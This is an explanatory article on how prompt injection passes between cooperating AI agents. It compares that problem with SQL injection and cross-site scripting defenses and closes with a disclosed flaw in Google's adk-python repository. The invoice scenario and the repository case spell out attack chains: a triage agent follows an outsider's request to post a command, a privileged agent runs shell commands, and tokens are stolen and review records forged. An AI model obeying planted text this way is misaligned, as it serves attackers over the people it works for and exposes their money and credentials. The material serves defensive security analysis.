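# Sanitizing messages between AI agents so that outputs cannot act as instructions

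## How a message between agents becomes an instruction

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as sending email or running code, in several steps. When several agents share a job, each reads text that another wrote. If one picks up hostile text from a web page or a document, it can pass that text to the next agent, which may treat it as an instruction. A sanitizer is a component that tries to prevent this by removing, rewriting or restricting a message's content before the receiver reads it. Web developers had a similar problem with databases and browsers and largely solved it, but it is much less clear whether their methods work when every message is natural language.

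A tool is a program that the model can call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes how tool calls work. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model signals that its turn is over. Some tools only fetch a web page, but others delete files or move money, which is hard to undo.

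Developers often split a job among agents, with an orchestrator dividing up the task and handing parts of it to subagents. They do this mostly for practical reasons. In the documentation for its Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Anthropic explains that a subagent can read dozens of files without filling up the orchestrator's conversation, and that a developer can give each subagent only the tools it needs, so a subagent that reviews documents can't change them.

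### How the messages travel

In Anthropic's toolkit, the orchestrator starts a subagent by calling a tool, and one argument of that call is text describing the job. The orchestrator passes on only that text unless the developer or the model chooses to copy the whole conversation. When the subagent finishes, the orchestrator receives its final message as the tool's result, but none of what the subagent read, including the files its report is based on.

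Other systems use a shared prompt. Microsoft's *Group Chat Orchestration* describes a system in which an orchestrator chooses which agent speaks next and all the agents see the full conversation history, so every other agent sees whatever one agent adds from then on. Agents can also communicate on a platform that neither of their developers runs. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A comment thread in a code repository can serve the same purpose.

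Two open standards cover much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how an agent uses a tool or resource, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) takes this distinction from the A2A specification. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month for MCP's developer kits, and Ghumare counts over 150 organizations behind A2A, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026.

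The standards define the format of a message but not what the message may cause its recipient to do. The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to get the user's consent before they invoke any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The caller sees a description of that agent, a task number and the task's states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan.

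### One sequence of tokens

These routes all merge inside the model, which reads a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Before each step, a chat template writes the whole conversation into that sequence, from the developer's setup text to the latest tool result, and adds special markers to show where each part begins and what kind of part it is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only those markers separate the contents of an email from the request of the user who asked about it. The same attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, processes both.

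Developers intend the markers to carry authority. OpenAI ranks instructions by origin, with its own fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, developer instructions, user instructions and default guidelines. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages rank last and have "No Authority". The model may use this text as information but should ignore any instructions in it unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

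This ranking is a goal of training, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in a tool result from steering what the model writes next. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers matter. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same for every role, the probes could learn only the markers' effect on those activations.

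The team then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, the probes assigned the reasoning passages an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. With all markers removed, the average was 83 percent. When the team wrapped the entire conversation in user markers, the average was still 85 percent, and the probability of the passages being user text was 2 percent. The case closest to an agent's work is text that sounds like a user but arrives inside tool markers. Across the models in that test, the probes assigned such text only about a 9 to 20 percent probability of being tool text.

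So how a passage sounded mattered more than its label. The probe readings also predicted behavior, which eases the concern that a probe can pick up a signal the model makes little use of. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the probes showed the least role confusion and 70 percent when they showed the most.

The labels and the training around them still have some value. In another of the paper's tests, with a plain fake command planted in a web page, most models complied at most 2 percent of the time, though gpt-oss-20b complied 26 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues doubt that the low rates come from models tracking where text originates. A model can also resist because the attack resembles ones from its training, and that resistance may not carry over to new kinds of attack. They cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks,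 whose makers revise them against the defense being tested, succeeded nearly every time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's wishes instead of those of its user or developer. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, for instance as a user who tries to override the developer's setup text. Injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. An indirect attacker needs no access to the system, only the ability to write something the agent will later fetch. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that influences the model scoring the applications.

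Computer security calls the underlying fault a confused deputy, meaning a component that holds privileges and unwittingly uses them for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics in it. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

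Hardy could not trace the problem to any one line of code. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler could not reject such names, and a list of forbidden files would have needed an update with every new sensitive file. The compiler held authority from two sources, its maintainers and its caller, and had "no way to keep them apart". Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file. Users had no permission to write to the billing file, so they could not have passed a capability for it or made the compiler write to it.

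Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a slot meant for a file name, but an agent receives a paragraph in which the request, the facts and the attacker's addition are all the same kind of text. For this reason, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that the database remedy has no full equivalent for language models, and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks without counting on a cure.

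### The invoice

Suppose a company pays its bills with three agents. A reader agent summarizes each supplier's invoice. An orchestrator forwards the summary, with a request for payment, to a payments agent that can send money. An employee has asked the orchestrator to pay this week's invoices. A thief who got into a supplier's mailbox has added a sentence to one of them, asking the customer to use a new bank account.

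The reader agent reads the sentence in a file that it opened with a tool, so the sentence has no authority under OpenAI's ranking. It can also do little harm yet, because the reader agent cannot pay anyone. But the agent's job is to report what matters in the invoice, and a change of bank details matters. A good summary will mention the change, quite possibly in more businesslike words than the thief used.

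The orchestrator reads only the reader agent's summary of the invoice, which arrives as a tool result and states that the supplier has a new account. This text still has no formal authority, but it now looks like a finding by another agent in the same system. Unless the reader agent attributed the claim to the invoice, the orchestrator can't tell from the summary whether the agent checked it or only repeated it.

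Recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running subagents, scan a subagent's final message before the orchestrator reads it. The scan neutralizes text that imitates the program's control tags or the start of a new conversation turn, and it flags mentions of permission settings. It never removes or rewords anything. A polite sentence about a bank account matches none of these patterns, so it reaches the orchestrator unchanged and unflagged.

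Next, the orchestrator tells the payments agent to pay the supplier using the new account number, which is now part of the task. The payments agent receives this message as it would receive a user's request in an ordinary chat, and under A2A the message may even be labeled "user". Google's early A2A specification gives each message the role "user" or "agent". In Ghumare's sample code for version 1.0, the calling agent sends its request as "user", and the sample server passes the text of incoming messages directly to its own agent.

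The thief's sentence starts as text in an invoice, which no agent should obey, and becomes part of a payment order from the one party the payments agent exists to serve. This change of status is called boundary laundering. It happened without any agent breaking a rule. The payments agent used its permission to move money for someone who had no such permission, just as the compiler at Tymshare used its own permission for a user who lacked it.

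### Why the receiver cannot refuse all instructions

Agents cannot ignore all instructions from other agents, because delegation consists of instructions. If the payments agent ignored them, it would do nothing, since the orchestrator's entire message is an instruction. Ignoring instructions would also fail one step earlier, with the invoice, which is itself a request to pay a certain amount, by a certain date, into a certain account.

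OpenAI's ranking allows for this, because a higher-ranking instruction can delegate authority to a document. The employee who asked the orchestrator to pay the invoices delegated some authority to them, but it is hard to say how much. An invoice can presumably set the amount and the due date. Perhaps it can also set the account number if the company has never paid this supplier before, since the number has to come from somewhere. If an invoice changes an account already on file, a careful bookkeeper would telephone the supplier first. The employee's short request does not establish how far the invoice's authority extends, and neither does the sentence in the invoice, because an honest supplier that had changed banks would write much the same one.

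Abdelnabi and colleagues study a harder case, in which a user's assistant deals with agents that belong to other companies. They note that earlier defenses assume a trusted source, such as the user's query, can fix the agent's actions in advance. An assistant arranging a trip with a travel company's agent cannot work that way, because its next step depends on the other agent's answers, so it has to take some direction from outside. They also observe that attacks look like legitimate business communication, so a filter may detect nothing odd in any single message.

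The invoice system is easier in one respect because its control flow, meaning which tools the agents call and in what order, hardly varies. The agents read, summarize, and then pay, and a developer could fix that sequence in ordinary code. The thief would still get the money, because the attack changes only a value inside the plan.

The first question about any defense is whether it can make text inert, so that the receiving agent can use the information in the text without following instructions in it. If it can't, the second question is whether the designer can limit the damage from a hostile sentence that gets through. David C relays one rule for limiting damage from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For the invoice, this is safe but far too strict.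 A supplier has no right to move its customer's money, so a payments agent that had read the supplier's words, even at second hand, could pay nobody. A workable limit has to allow some details to come from the invoice, perhaps the amount up to a cap, while the account number comes from a source that messages from the supplier's mailbox cannot alter.

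## How web developers stopped SQL injection and cross-site scripting

SQL is the language in which most programs query their databases. In SQL injection, text that a program should only store or look up changes the command that the database runs. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a similar fault in web pages, where text that a site should only display runs as code in a visitor's browser. Both have reliable fixes, but these depend on properties of SQL and HTML that English may not share.

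### A query that changes shape

Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, give the example of an online shop that stores its customers' card numbers. To list a customer's cards of one type, the shop's program joins fixed pieces of SQL to whatever the customer's browser sends. For a customer called John who picks card type 2, the program produces this query:

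```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts
WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

The page may offer the card types in a menu, but nothing forces a visitor to use the menu. If someone sends `2 OR 1=1` instead of `2`, the query becomes:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts
WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1
```

The database now looks for rows where the name is John and the card type is 2, or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, every row matches, and the shop displays every card number it holds.

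As a precaution, the programmer made the program double each single quote in the input, so that nobody could close the quoted name early and add SQL after it. But the card type is a number, and numbers in SQL aren't quoted, so the attacker could add SQL there without using a quote.

The standard fix is a parameterized interface, which takes the command and the data separately. The developer writes the query with a question mark in place of each value and passes the values in another step:

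```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts
WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?
```

PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its database protocol describes two ways for the server to handle a query. In the simple version, a program sends one string, which the server parses and runs immediately. In the extended version, the server parses query text containing placeholders into a prepared statement, then binds values to the placeholders and runs the result.

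The server has already parsed the query as two conditions joined by AND when `2 OR 1=1` arrives. It tries to read the input as a number and reports an error. If the column held text, the server would look for a row with exactly those eight characters in that column. Once the connection is open, every message also begins with its type and length, so the server counts bytes instead of searching for an end marker that an attacker could supply.

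### What counts as an injection

A list of dangerous strings can't define injection, because the same string can be dangerous in one place and harmless in another. Su and Wassermann point out that a command to delete a table of employees is a statement when it stands alone, but only a strange piece of text inside quotation marks.

Their definition uses the parse tree, the diagram that a parser builds to show how the parts of a query fit together. The whole query is at the top and branches into clauses and conditions, with individual names and numbers at the bottom. In the legitimate query, the customer sent the number 2, and one node of the tree covers exactly that input.

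The attacker's input has no such node. Its `2` is part of the comparison with the card type, while `1=1` is a new comparison on the other side of an OR. The smallest node that covers the whole input also covers the programmer's condition about John's name. The input has therefore changed the structure of the query instead of only supplying a value.

To state this formally, let the application P turn the inputs i₁, …, iₙ into a query q = P(i₁, …, iₙ), and let fₖ be whatever cleaning it applies to input k. The developer chooses a set U of grammatical units that an input may supply, such as a number, a name or a whole condition. The query is an attack if both of these hold:

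- q has a valid parse tree.
- For at least one k, the cleaned input fₖ(iₖ) appears in q but does not make up one complete unit from U in that tree.

The first condition excludes queries that would simply fail to run. The second allows a policy to be strict or generous, depending on U.

Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a program called SQLCheck. It puts a pair of random markers around each input, and the markers stay with the text while the application builds its query. SQLCheck then parses the query with a modified grammar that allows markers only around a complete permitted unit. If the query parses, SQLCheck removes the markers and sends the query to the database. Otherwise, it blocks the query. Su and Wassermann prove that this procedure allows every grammatical query that is not an attack under the definition and blocks all others.

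Su and Wassermann also tested SQLCheck on five web applications, each in two programming languages. It blocked all 36,848 attack queries and allowed all 7,648 legitimate ones, adding about 3 milliseconds per query. An independent group had collected the attacks from published exploits, so nobody had written them to defeat SQLCheck. Su and Wassermann note that the markers were only four letters long, so an attacker could find them by trying every combination and then forge them. Their remedy is to escape any marker that already appears in the input.

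Parameters guarantee the query's structure, but not that a value is true or that the user has the right to use it. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, warns that an attacker can replace one legal value with another that they have no right to use. If a customer sent someone else's account number, the query would still be well formed, so parameters would not stop it. The application has to check which data each user may see, and OWASP also advises giving each database account as few privileges as possible. The thief's bank account number in the invoice example is a value of this kind.

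### What parameters cannot carry

A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for a table name, a column name, or a sort direction, because these are part of the command.

For such cases OWASP recommends an allow-list, which means the program accepts only the values on a list and refuses everything else. The program compares the user's choice with the list and inserts a table name from its own code, so the user's text never enters the query. For sorting, the program can convert the user's choice to true or false and use that value to select the SQL keyword.

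A looser approach, from the software company Paragon Initiative Enterprises, accepts any table name that starts with a letter and contains only letters, digits and underscores. This protects the structure of the query, but a user could still name a table that the developer never meant to expose.

OWASP strongly discourages the older method of escaping all user input before inserting it into the query. Escaping means rewriting special characters so that the parser treats them as ordinary text. The correct way to escape depends on the database, and OWASP says it cannot guarantee that escaping will prevent every injection.

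Some applications need users to supply more than a value. Su and Wassermann mention Bugzilla, a system for tracking software bugs, which lets people save search conditions and reuse them. A condition that is always true is not an attack there, since it only produces a longer list of bugs. SQLCheck can allow this if the developer adds whole conditions to U, whereas a bound parameter can't hold a condition. The developer has to decide how much of the language users may write. Messages between agents are more like Bugzilla's saved searches than the shop's card type, because an orchestrator's request has to change what the subagent does.

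### Safe in storage, unsafe in use

Parameters also protect only the query that uses them. In second-order injection, a program stores hostile text safely but later inserts it directly into a new command.

GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-3x67-4c2c-w45m* (March 2026) describes a "safe write, unsafe read" flaw in Admidio, membership software for clubs and other groups. Admidio let logged-in users design their own lists by choosing columns, sort directions and filter conditions. It saved these choices safely with prepared statements, which stored the text exactly as the user had written it. But it later read the choices back and inserted them directly into new queries, so a user could read, change or delete anything in the database.

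A developer can easily make this mistake because the text now comes from the application's own database, which feels like a trusted source. The prepared statement kept the text from acting as SQL on the way in but did not clean it. In boundary laundering between agents, hostile text similarly gains trust from the component that passes it on. SQLCheck avoids the problem by marking every input that will enter a query, whatever its source.

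### One string in four places

Su and Wassermann treat cross-site scripting as another case of the same flaw, with an HTML page in place of the query. The attacker's text becomes a script, and the browser, another confused deputy, runs it with the visitor's access to the site. The script can then steal the visitor's data or impersonate them.

Cross-site scripting is harder to prevent than SQL injection because a web page mixes several languages. As OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains, browsers parse HTML, JavaScript, style rules and web addresses differently, so each needs its own escaping. Developers therefore use contextual escaping, which rewrites special characters according to where the text will go.

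Take a harmless company name, `Kit's "R&D" <Lab>`, which a site wants to show exactly as written.

| Where the name goes | What goes wrong without escaping | Escaped form |
|---|---|---|
| Text between HTML tags | The browser takes `<Lab>` for a tag and doesn't display it | `Kit&#x27;s &quot;R&amp;D&quot; &lt;Lab&gt;` |
| An HTML attribute in double quotes | The first `"` ends the attribute | `Kit&#x27;s &quot;R&amp;D&quot; &lt;Lab&gt;` |
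| A JavaScript string in double quotes | The first `"` ends the string, and the browser tries to read the rest as code | `Kit\u0027s \u0022R\u0026D\u0022 \u003CLab\u003E` |
| A parameter in a web address | The `&` starts a new parameter | `Kit%27s%20%22R%26D%22%20%3CLab%3E` |

The same escaped form works in the first two rows, but only because the attribute's value is in quotation marks. Without them, the first space would end the value.

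The HTML form would be wrong in a script because browsers don't decode HTML codes there, so the name would contain a literal `&quot;`. The HTML parser reads the page before the JavaScript parser does and looks for the tag that closes the script, so the JavaScript form in the example escapes the angle brackets as well as the quotation marks.

The order of parsing matters too. Some HTML attributes contain JavaScript that runs when, for example, a visitor clicks a button. The browser undoes the HTML escaping in such an attribute before it parses the JavaScript, so HTML escaping alone gives no protection. If the company name is part of a web address inside a link, the developer has to escape the name for the address first and then escape the whole address for the attribute. If a user supplies the entire address, escaping isn't enough, because some kinds of address run code. OWASP again recommends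 an allow-list, which accepts only addresses that begin with http or https.

A filter at the entrance to an application can't escape a name properly, because the correct escaping depends on whether a page will later show the name as text or place it in a script. OWASP advises developers to escape as close as possible to the point of display.

In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (2022), Klein, Barber and colleagues studied sanitizing functions that developers had written for their own websites. Most were too narrow to stop an attack if a developer used them in a slightly different context. The team could automatically generate working exploits for 51.3 percent of those that were already vulnerable.

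### Templates, sanitizers and browser policies

Few developers will choose the right escaping by hand every time, so web frameworks now do much of it automatically. The developer writes a template with slots for the values, and the framework escapes each value as it fills the slot. OWASP reports that applications built with modern frameworks have fewer XSS bugs. Developers can still insert raw HTML when necessary. In React, a popular framework, the option for this is named `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

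Code that runs in the browser can often add text to a page without escaping it. If the code assigns a string to the `textContent` property of an ordinary page element, the browser inserts the string as text without parsing it as HTML. This is probably the closest thing a web page has to a bound parameter.

Neither method works when users are supposed to write formatted text. Escaping a forum post would show readers the codes for bold and italics instead of the formatting. An HTML sanitizer parses the post, keeps the elements on an allow-list and removes the rest, including scripts. OWASP recommends the DOMPurify library but warns that any change to the text after sanitizing can undo the protection.

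A sanitizer must also parse HTML the same way the browser does. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 server-side sanitizers, across five programming languages, on hard-to-parse HTML fragments. All 11 wrongly removed some harmless content, and the study automatically bypassed nine of them. In such a bypass, the sanitizer parses a fragment as harmless markup, but the browser parses it as a script. Sometimes the sanitizer itself makes harmless markup dangerous by rewriting it.

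One remedy is to let the browser do the sanitizing. According to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026), Firefox 148 was the first browser to include a standard sanitizer, which cleans untrusted HTML before it enters the page. A sanitizer inside the browser can use the browser's own parser, which should make it much less likely that the two interpret the same HTML differently.

A Content Security Policy limits what hostile markup can do once it has reached the browser. The policy is an allow-list, sent with the page, of the content the browser may load, so the browser may block a script that slips past the escaping. OWASP recommends this only as an additional layer. Mistakes in the policy are common, and a single strict policy for a whole company tends to break older applications, which then receive exemptions.

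Trusted Types, a feature of Chromium-based browsers, makes the browser's riskiest functions reject ordinary strings and accept only values that have passed through code the developer has approved. If a developer forgets this step, the result is an error instead of a vulnerability. OWASP calls Trusted Types one of the few controls that eliminate whole classes of XSS arising inside the browser.

### Why blocklists and firewalls failed

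Developers also tried blocklists, which reject listed input and permit everything else. These have worked poorly because attackers can disguise an attack by changing its encoding or spacing, or by using an equivalent expression. A blocklist can also turn away legitimate users without providing much safety. In Su and Wassermann's example, a ban on single quotation marks rejects a customer called O'Brian but does nothing to stop an attack through a numeric field.

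A web application firewall applies this idea to a whole site. It inspects each request before the application receives it, usually by comparing it with patterns from known attacks. Some also use machine learning. OWASP does not recommend web application firewalls for preventing XSS. It says that they are unreliable, that people regularly discover new ways around them, and that they can't detect attacks that take place entirely within the browser.

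Even a firewall with good patterns can fail if it parses a request differently from the application behind it. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WAFFLED* with attacks that all five firewalls in the study normally blocked. They left the attack text unchanged and altered only the surrounding parts of the request, which specify how to divide it into fields. They counted a bypass only if the application behind the firewall parsed the request and recovered the attack text.

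The team identified 1,207 distinct bypasses from 373,670 requests, across pairs of firewalls and web frameworks. According to the paper's abstract, all five firewalls were bypassed, but according to its results, Amazon's was not. Every framework tested was vulnerable to at least one bypass.

Akhavani and colleagues also note that most firewalls let a request through if they can't parse it. Their own tool, HTTP-Normalizer, instead holds requests strictly to the published standards, and it corrected or blocked every bypass in the study. Enforcing the standards removed the ambiguity that the attacks relied on, so the tool did not need to recognize any attack.

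### How common the flaws still are

Neither flaw has disappeared. MITRE, a US nonprofit, ranks software weaknesses every year, and its latest list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), puts cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. The ranking draws on 39,080 public records of flaws in particular products, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Records of cross-site scripting rose by more than 3,000 in a year, and records of SQL injection by almost 1,000.

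Some of the increase comes from better record-keeping. The total number of records grew, and publishers named the underlying weakness in 67 percent of them, up from 53 percent.

These figures and David C's statement, in the National Cyber Security Centre post, that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites" can both be true, because they measure different things. MITRE counts reported flaws in all kinds of software, and each flaw adds one record, however widely the program is used, so the count doesn't show what proportion of websites are vulnerable. A high rank also doesn't mean that attackers use that type of flaw most often. MITRE lists seven cross-site scripting flaws and four SQL injection flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection, which ranks ninth.

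Web developers can prevent SQL injection by passing values to a query as parameters, because no wording of a value can then change the query's structure. The flaw returns when someone goes back to building queries by joining strings, as in Admidio.

### What the fixes depend on

All of these defenses need a fixed grammar. SQL has exact rules for where a value begins and ends. With those rules, Su and Wassermann could prove a result about every possible input, including attacks nobody had yet invented, which they couldn't have done by testing a sample of attacks.

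The grammar is useful only if a deterministic parser applies it, meaning one that always reads the same text the same way. Any component that checks the text must also parse it the same way as the component that acts on it. The server-side sanitizers and the firewalls had deterministic parsers, but these differed from the parsers in the browser and the application.

The developer must also know where the text will be used. A string that is safe in an HTML paragraph may be unsafe in a script, and text that is safe in one query may be dangerous when a program reuses it in another. Templates work well because each slot has a known place in the page.

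These conditions are enough when the text only has to be stored, compared or displayed. A customer's name, for example, does not need to change the structure of the query that looks it up. Where users did need some control over the query or page, as with sort orders, saved searches and formatted posts, developers had to list in advance what they would permit.

### Does the comparison with SQL mislead?

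David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection "dangerous" because it encourages people to expect a similar fix. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, and parameterized queries keep the two separate. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, a process that doesn't distinguish instructions from data. David C therefore considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

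On this view, the popular research on detecting injections, training models to prioritize real instructions, and marking the data in a prompt shares a weakness, because all three methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C accepts that marking can make attacks harder, but is wary of blocklists because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways.

According to David C's post, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves. Better habits and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and David C fears a similar wave of attacks.

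The point about tokens is strong, but it doesn't prove that separation inside a model is impossible. A computer's memory contains only bytes, with no natural difference between code and data, yet David C cites a feature of Arm processors that tags memory and enforces a separation. Separation depends on a mechanism that enforces the label every time, whatever the labeled content is. The processor checks its tags by a fixed rule. Today's models learn from training how much weight to give a role marker, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage could outweigh its marker. That is good evidence about current models, but a future design might enforce the labels more strictly, and David C's "very possible" allows for that.

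The argument rules out much less outside the model. David C recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and emphasizes them more than keeping hostile text away from the model. Such software can meet the conditions that made the web defenses work. A tool call has a fixed format, a conventional program can parse it the same way every time, and the program knows which tool will receive it. If the program never lets an agent that reads outside documents make payments, no wording in a document can change that rule. Developers can build on this by passing data and instructions through separate channels.

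David C's advice to aim for fewer and less harmful attacks rather than a cure seems right for the system as a whole, but restricting an agent's access can prevent a particular action entirely. An agent can't send money, even if it follows an attacker's instructions, when it has no access to a payment tool and no way to influence an agent that does.

An agent that has to both read the document and affect the payment is harder to secure. Software around the model can require an account number to have the right format, just as a database can require a card type to be a number, but the format doesn't show whether the number came from the company's records or from a thief. Web applications have always handled that kind of question separately, by checking who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. This check is more difficult with an agent because the model may have combined several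 sources before it produced the number. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

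## The Google repository where one agent gave orders to another

Google develops its Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, a toolkit for building agents, in the public GitHub repository google/adk-python. In 2026 it also ran agents there to help maintainers handle outside contributions. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) showed how an outsider could get one of these agents to give orders to another agent that outsiders weren't allowed to use. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems, and reported the flaw to Google in June before publishing it on August 3.

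Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository, for example to report a bug, or open a pull request to propose a change to the code. People discuss both in comments, and a proposed change takes effect only when a maintainer merges it. A repository can also have workflows, which are scripts that run on a temporary server whenever a certain event occurs, such as a new comment.

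### Two tiers of agents

Google's first tier was open to the public. When someone opened a pull request, a workflow started a triage agent that could only read the pull request, label it and comment on it. In December 2025, for example, the agent thanked ryanaiagent (2025) for a pull request, said it seemed to have no tests, and asked for some.

The second tier was for maintainers, who triggered it with a comment that began by mentioning Google's Gemini agent. An ordinary script, called the dispatcher, checked who had written the comment and started one of two workflows. The agent either reviewed the pull request or took the comment as its prompt and followed whatever instructions it contained.

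The dispatcher accepted commands only from people GitHub labels as owners, members or collaborators of the repository. On June 5, DevVaibhav07 (2026), an outside contributor, called this check "the correct pattern" and proposed adding it to three workflows that any GitHub user could start and that had access to secret keys. Lisichkin had already reported a way around the check.

The check depended on the commenter's identity. Google had the triage agent post through adk-bot, a regular user account with collaborator status, rather than one of GitHub's bot accounts. The agent used a personal access token, a long-lived credential that lets a program act as the account. The dispatcher would therefore treat a comment from the triage agent as a command from a collaborator.

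### From a pull request to a command

The attack takes four steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request and includes a request to the triage agent in the description.
2. The triage agent reads the description, follows the request and posts a comment that the outsider has worded.
3. GitHub shows adk-bot, a collaborator, as the comment's author.
4. The dispatcher checks the author and the opening words, finds both acceptable, and starts the privileged agent with the comment as its prompt.

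This is the same boundary laundering as in the invoice example, but here it is on public record. The outsider's words had no authority in the pull request but gained a collaborator's authority when they appeared in the comment. The triage agent never had permission to start the privileged agent. Its three tools were very limited, but one of them could post text, and the dispatcher treated some text as a command.

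Another researcher had already made the live triage agent post a harmless marker, so Lisichkin knew that outsiders could influence its comments. To test whether such a comment would start the second agent, Lisichkin recreated the setup in Pillar's lab, with a personal account in the role of adk-bot. The triage agent ignored the planted request at first, because its instructions told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin presented the request as a routine step under those guidelines. Like the change of bank details in the invoice, the request contained little hostile language for a filter to detect.

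The copied dispatcher then started the privileged agent, which posted a list of its tools. The list included one for running shell commands, which Lisichkin had thought the agent lacked. Google had connected the agent to a limited set of GitHub functions, but the configuration file left out the setting that restricts built-in tools, so the agent could run any command on the server. An attacker could use this to steal the temporary token that GitHub had issued for the job.

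That token could not change the code, but it could write to issues and pull requests. Lisichkin at first considered this a weak permission, yet it includes editing other people's comments, approving changes as GitHub's own automation account, and dismissing reviews. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker could use it on a pull request that hid malicious code. The attacker would wait for a collaborator to look at the pull request and ask a colleague for a review, then open a second pull request to hijack the agents. Using the stolen token, the attacker would rewrite the collaborator's comment as a request for an automated review, post a favorable review, and replace the "needs review" label with one for approved changes, so that a maintainer would see a complete record of a review that never took place.

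### An allow-list that checked only the first word

Google added another pair of agents over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery and, judging by the dates, before it received the first report on June 2. An analysis agent ran whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue or pull request, and posted its findings as adk-bot. When a collaborator commented on an issue with a particular command, a repair agent wrote a fix and opened a pull request. The new pair had the same flaw, because an outsider could write an issue that led the analysis agent to post the command.

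The new agents could also run commands on the server. The one safeguard was that their script rejected any command containing certain special characters and accepted the rest only if the first word was the name of one of two programs for working with repositories. This was an allow-list, the method OWASP prefers for values that a query can't take as parameters, but Lisichkin found three ways around it.

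One of the permitted programs can launch other programs when given the right options, and the script never examined the options. The script also checked only commands, so the agent could write a file with any content and then have a permitted program run it. Both programs already had adk-bot's token, so an attacker could make changes on GitHub as adk-bot by using them as intended.

An outside contributor, adilburaksen (2026), reported in *fix(scripts): confine run_antigravity file tools to the workspace* that the agents could also open any file on the server, including one that held cloud credentials, and copy its contents into a public comment. An attacker could have done this without running a command. The proposed fix limited the agents' file tools to the project's folder. Google's analysis agent, which itself ran on the script being fixed, reviewed the proposal on June 9, called the flaw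 critical and recommended merging the fix.

Google's allow-list fixed only the first word of a command and left almost everything after it to the agent, unlike an allow-list of table names, where each entry is complete. In the terms of Su and Wassermann's definition of injection, the developer let the input supply far too large a unit. A safer list would contain whole operations, such as reading an issue, with a slot that accepts only the issue's number.

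### What Pillar demonstrated

The repair agent's server held adk-bot's token, a Google API key, and a key for a Google Cloud account. Lisichkin argued that an attacker could steal all three by opening an issue. Some parts of the two attacks have stronger evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An outsider can control what the triage agent posts | Another researcher did this on Google's live repository |
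| The triage agent's comment can start the privileged agent | Lisichkin did this in Pillar's copy |
| An attacker can forge the record of a review | Lisichkin did this in a test project |
| A maintainer would believe the record and merge the code | Nobody tested this |
| An issue can lead to the theft of adk-bot's token | Lisichkin sent Google a video of the full attack |
| The stolen token can change the main code | Unknown |
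| The cloud key gives access to Google services | Google confirmed that it did, including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models |

The scope of adk-bot's token is uncertain, and the workflow file is misleading about it. The file declared permission to write to the repository's contents, but this applies only to the temporary token that GitHub creates for each job, and the repair agent used adk-bot's token instead. Lisichkin says nobody outside Google could see what adk-bot's token allowed, and so did not assume it could change the main code. The post's timeline nevertheless describes the token as "broadly scoped" without giving a reason.

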